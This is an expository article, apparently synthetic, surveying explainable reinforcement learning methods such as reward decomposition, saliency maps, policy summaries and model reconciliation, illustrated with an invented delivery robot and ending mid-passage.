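# Tailoring explanations of learned agents to the task and to the user

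## Learned agents and the parts of their behaviour that can be explained

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to make the behaviour of learned agents understandable to people. A learned agent is a system that acts over time by following a policy acquired through training rather than written by hand, such as a game player, a warehouse robot or a driving system. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the agent tries out actions and its behaviour shifts toward those that earn more reward. An agent trained this way can become very capable even though the people around it, including its developers, can't say why it did one thing and not another. These people want explanations for different reasons. A developer may be looking for a fault, an operator may have to decide whether to send the machine out again, and a pedestrian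 may only want to know whether a self-driving car is going to stop. The word "user" here means anyone who receives an explanation.

### How an agent comes to prefer one action

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the agent's problem in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

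The agent is trained to maximise its return, the total reward it collects, rather than just the next reward. Most methods discount later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps late adds only about 5.9. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

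In an invented example, a delivery robot carrying parcels across a campus comes to a junction. The short route to the address is wet from the rain, and the long route is dry. The robot's Q-value is 1.0 for the short route and 3.5 for the long one. It picks the action with the higher Q-value, so it takes the long route.

Where does a number like 3.5 come from? In Q-learning, a common training algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

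Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that midway through training the robot's estimate for the long route is 3.0. The robot takes that route, earns no reward on the first stretch, and reaches a spot where its best action has a Q-value of 5.0. With γ at 0.9, the bracketed term is 0 + 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5, and with α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 3.15. Many such corrections bring it to 3.5. The procedure keeps the latest estimate and discards the events that changed it, so it leaves no record of why the estimate is 3.5.

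In a small enough world, the Q-values fit into a table with one row per state, which a patient person could read. A robot whose state includes a camera image would need more rows than any computer could hold. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a function with very many adjustable weights that takes in the state and returns Q-values or action probabilities. Training spreads what the agent has learned across those weights. Typically no single weight represents wet paving or a late parcel, so an engineer could not find a rule by reading a printout of the weights.

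The standard illustration is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators and changed the course of the game. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) write in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. Go has the advantage of fixed rules and finitely many positions, which a robot on a wet campus does not have.

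### What two Q-values leave unanswered

The robot's developer could answer the question "why the long way?" by showing that its value, 3.5, is higher than the alternative's, 1.0. This correctly describes how the robot selected its action, but it is almost useless for most purposes.

A Q-value is a sum, so the figure of 1.0 combines everything the designers chose to reward or penalise, such as punctuality, falls and battery charge. Different mixtures of these could give the same total. The gap of 2.5 is in units of reward, which only someone who knows how the designers set the rewards can interpret. The values are also estimates, so a robot that slipped on its first attempt and hardly ever tried the short route again might rate it as low as one that had tried it a thousand times. And because a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy afterwards, the short route might be bad only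 for this robot, which takes puddles too fast, and good for a more careful one.

The two numbers also don't show what the robot would do if the rain stopped or the parcel were urgent, or whether it avoids wet ground everywhere. These questions need explanations of different things, and it helps to separate those things before asking how to explain any of them.

### Five objects of explanation

Two recent overviews use different categories for what can be explained. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, AAAI 2026) distinguishes the sequence of decisions and whatever influenced it, the algorithm that produced the decisions, and the environment in which the agent acts. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the policy. These three targets subdivide Baier and colleagues' first category, so combining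 the two schemes gives five things to explain.

| Object | A question about the delivery robot | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did it take the long route just now? | The state at the junction and the expected results of each route |
| A sequence | Why did it go round, wait under the arcade and then double back? | How the steps depend on one another and on the goal |
| The whole policy | When does it prefer dry paths to short ones? | Regularities across many states |
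| The learning algorithm | How did it come to rate wet paving so low? | Training experience and the way the algorithm turned it into values |
| The environment | What counts as a wet path, and what does a fall cost? | States, transitions and rewards as the designers or the sensors represent them |

An explanation can be true and still mislead if it is about the wrong object. Suppose the robot's map marks the short route as wet because of yesterday's rain, but the path is now dry. "It avoids wet paths" accurately explains the robot's action, but a user who wants the problem fixed needs to know that the robot's model of the environment doesn't match the actual conditions. Baier and colleagues list such mismatches among the things that may need explaining, along with failures caused by a robot's physical limits.

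Questions about the learning algorithm come mostly from technical users. Some can be answered without explaining the algorithm, by pointing to a piece of training data, such as a single bad fall on a wet afternoon that lowered the estimate.

Research has covered these objects very unevenly. Saulières counted 176 works on explaining policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that the imbalance comes from habits formed in explaining classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Most work on explainable AI deals with classifiers and explains either one output or the whole model, because a classifier has no sequences of actions to explain. The count somewhat overstates the gap between policies and single actions, since the survey counts every readable policy as an explanation of a policy, even though a person can also use it to find the reason for a single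 action. The shortage of work on sequences is too large for this way of counting to explain.

### Local and global, post hoc and readable

The literature often distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which concern the policy as a whole. This division is enough for a classifier but too coarse for an agent, as a working group noted at a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany (documented in Baier, Keane and colleagues, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*). The group pointed out that an explanation can be narrow or wide both in the number of states it covers and in the length of time it covers. "It turned left here because the right-hand path is wet" covers one state and one moment. "From here it expects to reach the door in nine minutes without a fall" also starts from one state but covers a long stretch of time. "At every wet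 junction it takes the dry branch" covers many states, but only one step from each. Only an explanation that is wide in both respects describes the policy as a whole.

The other distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. Some researchers train a readable policy, one whose form a person can follow, such as a small decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. Others leave the neural network as it is and produce a post hoc explanation after training. One common post hoc device is a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers train to imitate the agent. Among the works on readable forms of a policy, Saulières found 54 that learn such a policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate for an opaque one. (Some authors also use "post hoc" for any explanation that comes after the behaviour is over, as opposed to during it. That is a matter of timing and has nothing to do with whether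 the policy is readable.)

A readable policy is what drives the agent, while a post hoc explanation is separate from the policy and may not match it. For example, a surrogate tree might contain the rule "if the short path is wet, go round" when the robot's network in fact responds to the dark colour of the paving. But even if the robot did run on that rule, a user could predict its choice at every junction and still not know what is bad about wet paths, because the rule leaves out the expected consequences that made avoiding them worthwhile.

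### What a sequence of decisions adds

If the robot also carried a classifier to read the address label on each parcel, the classifier would process each label independently, and an explanation could point to the smudged digit that caused a misreading. The robot's decisions at the junction are linked to its earlier ones since, as Dazeley and colleagues observe of reinforcement learning in general, an agent reaches its next state only because of the action it took in the last one.

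The effects of an agent's choice may arrive much later than the choice. Feature attribution, a family of methods borrowed from work on classifiers, scores how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. Researchers could apply it to the robot at the junction and might find that the moisture reading counted most. Baier and colleagues object that such a result leaves out how the action serves the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. A user would learn that wetness mattered, but not that the trouble lies at a flight of steps 200 metres further on. These methods are also harder to apply to agents. A researcher can alter a photograph in any way and run the classifier again, but participants at the Dagstuhl seminar remarked that one cannot easily sample an agent's behaviour at any chosen point in its state space.

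Goals are a second addition. Everybody knows what the label reader is for, but an agent may pursue sub-goals or switch between objectives, and Dazeley and colleagues note that people who share a space with it will not automatically know which one it is currently pursuing. The robot on the long route could be avoiding water or heading to a charging point. Baier and colleagues add that people readily treat such systems as having minds of their own, so an explanation may have to refer to the agent's intentions and beliefs. Such wording suits the listener, but a pair of Q-values contains no intentions or beliefs.

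A change of course can also be explained. Suppose the robot meets a parked van halfway along the dry route and turns back. Researchers in automated planning, a neighbouring field whose programs compute a series of actions from a model of the task, have long treated "Why do I need to replan at this point?" as a question that a system should be able to answer. A trained agent may have no plan to revise. The van changes the state, and the same policy maps the new state to a different action. But if the developer retrained the robot overnight, the policy itself has changed, and the robot may now take the short route from the junction where it used to go round. The two cases look alike to a person on the pavement, but they call for different explanations and different adjustments to the person's mental model (their beliefs about the task and how the robot behaves). One group at the Dagstuhl seminar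 asked for consistency, so that an agent whose reasons have changed accounts for the difference between its earlier explanation and its present one.

### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

Before deep learning, expert systems reasoned with if-then rules that their builders had collected from human specialists. These systems could explain a piece of advice by retracing the rules behind it, a method Shortliffe and Buchanan discussed in the mid-1970s. Developers long regarded the ability to explain as essential for putting expert systems to use. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha judge that the traces fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet an explanation. The same objection applies to learned agents, since even a perfect printout of an agent's calculations would not be enough to explain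 its behaviour.

Machine learning then produced systems with no rules to trace. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI, which gave the modern field much of its identity. The programme was aimed at people who depend on a system's decisions and would ask questions such as "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" It covered two problem areas. In data analysis, which involved classification, intelligence analysts sift recommendations from large data sets. In autonomy, which involved reinforcement learning, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions, receives an explanation of their behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate next. Baier and colleagues blame the field's early concentration on single decisions partly on the kinds of system the programme emphasised. However, its eleven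 development teams were more evenly split than that suggests, with eight working on data analysis and six on autonomy, including three that worked on both.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (2021), a retrospective on work within the programme, describes what are still the main difficulties. Explanations had to be closely tailored to their scenario. Causal models made rich explanations possible, but presenting them to people was not always straightforward. Users formed mistaken mental models of the agents, and many agents that seemed to perform well turned out to be brittle and hard to explain at all.

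This history raises four questions. How should an explanation fit the task and the user? How can an explanation identify what caused an agent's action when the action depends on both a trained network and a changing world? How should we judge whether an explanation is good, given that, by Saulières's count, only 55 of 238 papers in the field tested their method in a user study? And how much does making an agent explainable reduce its task performance? Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between performance and explainability, with the most accurate methods often the least explainable, but they described their graph of it as "notional".

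## Choosing an explanation for the question at hand

Suppose the developer of the delivery robot hears that the robot still takes the long route on dry days. The explanation she needs would be of little use to a porter at the junction, a campus manager choosing between two suppliers' robots, or a courier who meets the robot at a door.

The table below is a first attempt to assign a form of explanation to each of their tasks. It mostly uses three methods. Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into a separate amount for each kind of reward. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that seem to influence the action most. A policy summary is a short selection of scenes from the agent's behaviour.

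| Task | Question about the robot | Forms that could answer it | Forms that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Why does it go round when the path is dry? | Reward decomposition, saliency map | A policy summary, which shows the odd behaviour but not its source |
| Predicting the next action | Which way will it turn here? | Scenes from similar junctions, a comparison of the expected results of each route | A saliency map alone, which marks a cue but not the direction of its effect |
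| Choosing between agents | Which robot should do the evening round? | A policy summary of each | An explanation of a single decision |
| Judging an update | Is the new version better than the old one? | Old and new behaviour side by side | An explanation of the new version alone |
| Coordinating in real time | Will it stop at the door? | A brief signal of the next move | Any chart or video that takes longer to read than the robot takes to arrive |

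These entries match each explanation to the question by content alone. User studies support some of them and complicate others, depending on how the methods work.

### Comparing two actions by type of reward

The robot's Q-values of 1.0 and 3.5 each mix several kinds of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the kinds apart. Before training begins, the designers split the reward into types that mean something to people, such as delivery, time and damage. The agent learns one Q-value for each type c and picks the action with the highest sum:

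Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

With invented figures, the robot's two totals at the junction break down like this:

| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Time | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Damage | −5 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.5 | +2.5 |

The last column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. It is contrastive because it explains why the robot took the long route instead of the short one. Delivery does not account for the choice, since the robot expects to deliver the parcel either way.

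With many reward types the column becomes long, so the researchers also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It consists of the chosen action's largest advantages, taken in descending order until their sum exceeds the action's total disadvantage. Here the total disadvantage is the time loss of 2. The damage advantage of 4.5 exceeds it, so damage alone is a sufficient reason for going round.

The second part of the formal definition lists the critical disadvantages, which are the fewest that outweigh the selected advantages once the smallest of those advantages is left out. The robot's only selected advantage is less damage, so nothing remains when it is left out, and the time loss is the critical disadvantage. The robot went round because it expected less damage, and it needed that reason because the long route is slower. Selecting reasons shortens the explanation only slightly when there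 are three types of reward, but the researchers mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward function added up more than ten.

The accuracy of the amounts for each type depends on the training method. An earlier method, HRA, calculates each amount as though the agent would afterwards act only to maximize that type. The robot's time value would then be based on the quickest way onward and its damage value on the driest, so their sum would describe a trip that is both quick and dry, which no route offers. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update the amount for every type using the action with the highest total. They prove that when the values fit in a table, this converges to the correct amount for each type.

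The difference appeared in a small grid world where agents looked for treasure. An agent trained with HRA stopped directly below a treasure chest and kept pushing against a wall until the run ended. The decomposed values showed that the agent was putting off taking the treasure, which would end the run, because it expected to collect some gold as well.

In a simulated moon landing, the researchers found faults in agents that were landing safely. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Another agent had large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties, and the researchers traced the error to the procedure that adjusted the network's weights. An undivided Q-value would not have revealed these faults. But these are the researchers' own case studies,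 and they did not compare developers who had the charts with developers who did not.

Decomposition would show the developer with the dry-day problem that the robot still expects damage on the short route, but not what in the robot's surroundings causes that expectation. The method also has to be in place before training, so it cannot be used on a robot that someone else has already trained on a single combined reward.

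### Altering the input to see what matters

A saliency map can often be made for a finished agent, commonly by altering one part of the input, running the agent again and recording how much its output changes. The choice of output to compare makes a large difference. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps two black pieces. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so older methods marked the queen as important even though it has nothing to do with the trap.

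Their method, SARFA, gives each feature of the input a score in five steps:

1. Remove or blur the feature, which turns the state s into an altered state s′.
2. Obtain the agent's Q-values for all actions in both states.
3. Convert the Q-values in each state into shares that add up to 1, using exp(Q) for each action divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. The fall in the chosen action's share is Δp.
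4. Leave out the chosen action, recompute the shares among the remaining ones, and measure how much they differ between s′ and s with a standard quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D. Set K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing changed and approaches 0 as the change grows.
5. Combine the two results as S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose the robot can also wait at the junction, with a Q-value of 1.0, the same as the short route. The long route's share is then 0.86. Erasing the moisture reading removes the expected damage from the wet path, so the short route's Q-value rises to 5.5 and the long route's share drops to 0.12, a Δp of 0.74. The short route now dominates the remaining actions, which gives a D of 0.63 and a K of 0.61, so the moisture reading scores 0.67. If erasing the battery reading lowers all three Q-values by 1, the shares stay the same and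 the battery reading scores 0.

An older method from Iyer and colleagues uses only the change in the chosen action's Q-value. It would score the battery 1 and the moisture reading 0, since the long route is worth 3.5 with or without the reading. SARFA is clearly better here, but it still lowers the moisture reading's score. K would have been 1 and the score 0.85 if the shares of the remaining actions had not changed. Puri and colleagues designed this reduction for features that matter only to other actions, such as a black pawn whose removal improves a rival move. However, wetness also affects the choice through the rival action, and someone asking "why not the short route?" wants to know about exactly that effect.

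Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who each attempted 15 puzzles. Players solved 72.41 per cent with SARFA maps, 56.67 per cent with no map, 40.84 per cent with an older type by Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60 per cent with the maps of Iyer and colleagues. (The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures.) These results suggest that a poor map can be worse than none. However, the experiment tested whether a map helped players solve the puzzles, not whether they understood the program, Stockfish 10, which was a search engine with a hand-built evaluation rather than a learned agent.

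Saliency maps are best suited to finding a cue that the agent should not be using. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment on an agent that had learned to rely on an added hint, which was correlated with the best action but did not cause it. The agent performed well, so the problem was not visible in its scores, but the saliency maps showed that it was responding to the hint. Similarly, a map for the robot might highlight the dark colour of the paving.

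Such a map would miss some faults. Puri and colleagues point out that removing features cannot show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square in chess. They also alter one feature at a time, which can mislead when features carry overlapping information. If the robot had two moisture sensors and could manage with either, erasing just one would change little, so both would score close to 0. Removal can also produce impossible states, such as a chess position without a king, for which the agent's output means little.

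Even a correct saliency map leaves the user to guess how the marked feature affects the agent's choice. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such guesses by intervening in the games and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for learned agents as mainly an exploratory tool, supported by little systematic measurement.

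### Selecting scenes that show how an agent behaves

The manager choosing between two robots has no single decision to ask about. She could watch each robot for a day, but most of what she saw would be driving along empty paths. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the scenes automatically. Their algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of every state it passes through:

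I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The robot's junction has an importance of 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. A fork between two dry paths worth 3.5 and 3.4 has an importance of only 0.1, because the paths are almost equally good. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of the most important states and replaces the least important when it finds a more important one. It shows each state in a clip that includes what came before and after. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary to keep the clips from all showing the same kind of scene.

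Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose which of two Pacman-playing agents should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The three agents used in the study had trained for different lengths of time and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps. Participants chose correctly far more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play (odds ratio 12.09), and somewhat more often than with random clips (2.38). The opening clips were most misleading for the pair with the largest difference in skill, probably because the best agent took more risks early and some participants mistook this for bad play. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips, and the more varied summaries helped most with the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

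This is good support for the table's entry on choosing between agents, at least where one is better than the other. But the importance score comes from the agent's own Q-values. A robot that has never learned that the steps by the library are dangerous will give them a low importance, and its summary may leave out the scene the manager most needs to see. The score also depends on the worst available action, however unlikely. If driving into a pond had a value of −50, every spot beside the pond would count as important. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) avoided a similar problem in Pacman, where some actions are redundant, by subtracting the second-best Q-value instead of the worst.

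Separate summaries are also hard to compare, because one robot's clips may show wet junctions and the other's crowded doorways. *I Don’t Think So* (2021) instead summarises the disagreements between two policies, which shows both agents in the same situation. None of these summaries gives reasons for an agent's behaviour, so the manager can see that one robot avoids the library steps, but she has to work out for herself whether it is avoiding falls or crowds.

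### Predicting the next action

The porter at the junction wants a prediction, and the evidence that saliency maps help people predict an agent's behavior is weaker than one might expect. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could predict Pacman's next move from saliency maps that marked whole objects, such as pellets and ghosts. Participants could match the maps to the right scenes in the game. But in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues reviewed the prediction tests by Iyer's group and a second group and found no clear advantage for saliency maps.

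*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early study of explanations for learned agents. The researchers recruited 124 people with no training in AI and built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the decomposed rewards, one saw both, and a control group saw only the action and its effect on the game. At the end, all participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

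Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). When the groups were pooled to compare everyone who had seen a given form with everyone who had not, reward bars made a significant difference (p = .0123), but saliency maps did not (p = .0858). Each group had only about 30 people, so either form might still help on its own.

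Participants seem to have learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. All eight who noticed a fault in the agent's values had seen reward bars. The fault was that the agent expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because sometimes attacking friends at random during training had affected its estimates. Ten of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps, but this is weak evidence because about half of all participants had seen them.

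Participants' predictions varied so much between decision points that no form of explanation was best overall. At one point, everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly, because the agent's choice depended on how much weight it gave to its own health, which the saliency maps showed. At another, where the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, 77 per cent of participants were wrong, and most of those who were right had seen reward bars. At four of the 14 points, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly with no explanation.

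Explanations that forecast outcomes may suit prediction better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) explains an action by giving the outcome expected after each future step, up to a fixed limit. For the robot's short route, it might give a negligible chance of a fall for the first six steps and a 20 per cent chance at the seventh, where the path goes down some stairs. Reward decomposition would show the same danger as a single amount for damage, without showing when it arises. The porter could use these forecasts to see what will follow from an action, but to predict which action the robot will take, the porter would still need to compare the forecasts for both routes and know how the robot weighs them.

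### Judging whether an update helped

When a developer retrains the robot in response to complaints, the manager has to decide whether to keep the new version. People tend to assume that an update is an improvement, particularly if it follows their own feedback. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways to help people judge updates. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280.

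Participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it earned points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls, lava and each step it took. They corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed a new policy, chosen from a set trained in advance because it agreed best with the corrections, and participants could accept or reject it. This happened five times. What they saw before deciding depended on their group:

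- 69 people received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the system adopted the new policy automatically.
- 62 people saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections.
- 76 people saw them side by side on a random board.
- 73 people saw them on a board chosen to make the difference between their scores as large as possible, which the researchers call a salient contrast.

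The salient contrast worked best for judging whether the new policy was better across a set of 18 boards. Its advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the salient contrast judged correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, against 42.0 per cent for people who saw the original board. The second group did worse than chance, which suggests that many of them accepted harmful updates because the agent had improved on the one board they saw. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When it had, people who saw the original board were right 89.8 per cent of the time, against 77.7 per cent for people who saw the salient contrast.

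Average satisfaction was nearly equal for the original board (4.98) and the salient contrast (4.90), so asking people which display they liked would not have revealed the difference. People who saw the salient contrast also ended up with better agents than those who saw random boards or only a notice.

Applying this to a real robot calls for caution. Each update in the study swapped one of six ready-made policies for another, and retraining may change behaviour in subtler ways. The main test statistics are too large to have come from one score per person, so the researchers apparently counted each person's repeated judgements separately, which makes the p-values look stronger than they should. The method also selects its board by scoring both policies with the reward function the user cares about. If a campus system could do that reliably, it could tell the manager which version was better.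 The method would be more useful where nobody has written down what the manager wants and she has to recognise it when she sees it. The system would then have to find revealing situations by some other measure, such as how far the two policies' routes diverge.

### Acting alongside the agent

The courier at the door has perhaps two seconds, which is too short for most of the explanations above. Anderson and colleagues gave participants eight minutes for most decisions and twelve for the first. Septon and colleagues replaced video clips with still images when they added reward bars, because the bars take time to read. In none of these studies did participants have to act at the same time as the agent, so the results give little guidance about what would help someone who does.

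Explanations can still help before or after the encounter. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system called RARE. When a person working with an agent misunderstands what their shared task rewards, RARE gives an explanation that corrects the misunderstanding. Its developers tested it with people on collaborative tasks. A courier who had learned this way that the robot is penalized more for a collision than for a delay would expect it to stop. At the door, she would need only a signal, such as a light that shows whether the robot is about to stop.

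### Why a fixed table is not enough

The developer's dry-day problem belongs to a single row of the table, but she may need several forms of explanation to solve it. The reward comparison shows her that the robot still expects damage of −5 on the short route. A saliency map then suggests that this expectation comes from the dark colour of the paving and not from the moisture sensor. To find out whether the robot makes the same mistake across the campus, she needs scenes of dark but dry paths, and HIGHLIGHTS would include these only if they scored high on importance. Each answer determines what she should ask next, and a table with one form per task cannot show that sequence.

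Studies that combined forms of explanation have had mixed results. Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to summaries of Pacman agents and asked participants to compare agents and to describe an agent's strategy. Participants did better on both tasks with summaries of important states than with summaries of states the agent was likely to visit. The saliency maps helped them recognise some aspects of the strategies, but in most cases did not significantly improve their performance.

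Septon and colleagues then tried reward bars in place of saliency maps, with 127 people judging highway-driving agents and 159 judging Pacman agents. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it preferred speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. Reward bars helped in both settings, while HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped only in Pacman. Combining the two was no better overall than showing reward bars on randomly sampled states, though it seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close in strength. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people shown the combination were right 55 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for those shown reward bars on sampled states. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

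The bars had an advantage in this experiment because, as the researchers acknowledge, a chart of what the agent values shows its priorities almost directly. The researchers trained their agents with HRA, the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues criticised. The bars therefore showed the amounts that the agents added up when choosing an action, but those amounts may have been a poor forecast of the rewards the agents would later collect. So even within one method, an explanation can suit a question about an agent's priorities but not one about its future rewards.

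Combining forms of explanation also takes up the user's attention. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the group with both forms had the best understanding at the end, but at three decision points it made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some participants tried to take every map and bar into account when a simple rule, such as attacking the enemy with the lowest health, would have given the right answer. At every decision point, the group with both forms also took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time that each form required by itself. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

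It therefore seems better to start from the exact question and add a second form of explanation only when the first leaves part of the question unanswered. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that people who find a decision obvious can ignore them. But users may not be good at noticing when they need more information. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The researchers suspect that viewers of a short summary often think they have seen enough because they cannot know what it left out.

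## Explaining to people who understand the task differently

Suppose two supervisors watch the delivery robot take the long route on a wet day, and both ask why it didn't take the short one. One thinks water can't harm the robot. The other knows it can, but thinks roadworks have blocked the long route. An explanation based only on their question would be the same for both, and would help at most one of them, because they are wrong about different parts of the task.

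Research on this problem began in automated planning. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticised systems that explained a plan only in terms of their own model of the task, calling this a soliloquy. It argued that an explanation should correct the user's model.

### Model reconciliation

A planning model describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action it gives a cost, the preconditions that must hold before the agent can act, and the effects. The agent computes the cheapest plan in its own model, M_R. The user judges that plan by a different model, M_H, in which another plan may look better. To reconcile the two, the system changes parts of M_H to match M_R, and the list of changes is the explanation. It is complete if the agent's plan π costs no more than any other plan π′ in the user's corrected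 model M′:

cost(π, M′) = min cost(π′, M′)

A minimally complete explanation is the shortest list of changes that achieves this.

The same idea applies to the values at the robot's junction. A supervisor who thinks water is harmless leaves out the expected damage of 5, so she values the short route at 6 and the long one at 3.5. One message about water damage lowers her value for the short route to 1, and the robot's choice of the long route then looks right to her. A supervisor who thinks the long route is blocked expects the delivery to fail there, so he leaves out the delivery reward of 8 and values that route at −4.5. The table gives invented values for these two supervisors and for a third who makes both mistakes.

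| Mistaken belief | Short and long route at first | After the water message | After "the long route is open" | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water is harmless | 6 and 3.5 | 1 and 3.5 | 6 and 3.5 | 1 and 3.5 |
| The long route is blocked | 1 and −4.5 | 1 and −4.5 | 1 and 3.5 | 1 and 3.5 |
| Both | 6 and −4.5 | 1 and −4.5 | 6 and 3.5 | 1 and 3.5 |

In the last row, neither message alone changes the supervisor's preferred route. The system therefore has to search through combinations of messages, because it would find nothing to tell this person if it tested them one at a time.

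A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Its tuck action does both. A user who doesn't know about either requirement wonders why the robot tucks, and it is enough to explain that driving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a separate crouching step. An explanation that no further correction can undo is called monotonic. For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

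The researchers tested their search on standard planning problems after deleting parts of the model at random to simulate a user's ignorance. When the two models differed in ten places, minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections in a block-stacking domain and one or two in a planetary rover domain. In a logistics domain with five differences, they contained four or all five. The search was slow because it had to check the plan against the alternatives in every candidate model. On the block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

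No people took part in those tests. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that users in later studies that displayed planning problems on maps understood such explanations and thought them necessary. However, several explanations can tie for shortest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. Counting corrections therefore can't determine which explanation a person would find most useful.

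### Learning what surprises people

The 2017 method needs the user's model in the same formal language as the agent's, but a supervisor can't write hers down. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaces the user's model with a labelling function. Given one step of the agent's behaviour and a set of messages, the function predicts whether a person who had received those messages would find the step explicable, meaning consistent with what they expect of the agent. The system then looks for a set of messages that takes little effort to convey and leaves few inexplicable steps. It does not represent why a step surprised the person.

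They tried this with 45 online workers who watched a simulated warehouse robot carry a fragile box to an inspection station. They excluded seven people who found nothing surprising in the first run, and trained a decision tree on the labels from the other 38. It predicted labels for held-out data with an average score of 0.935. It also predicted that people would accept the detour after one message saying that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. The formal method would have added that this box was fragile, but people could work that out for themselves.

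All the workers had read the same instructions and passed a test on them, so they started with similar beliefs. If some had thought water was harmless and others had thought the long route was blocked, a single labelling function would have had to predict two different answers to the same message.

### Inferring the type of user

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, assume that users fall into types whose members share a model of the task. The system doesn't know the types in advance, and users can't be expected to know which type they belong to. It therefore learns the types from a group of observers before it meets the person who needs an explanation:

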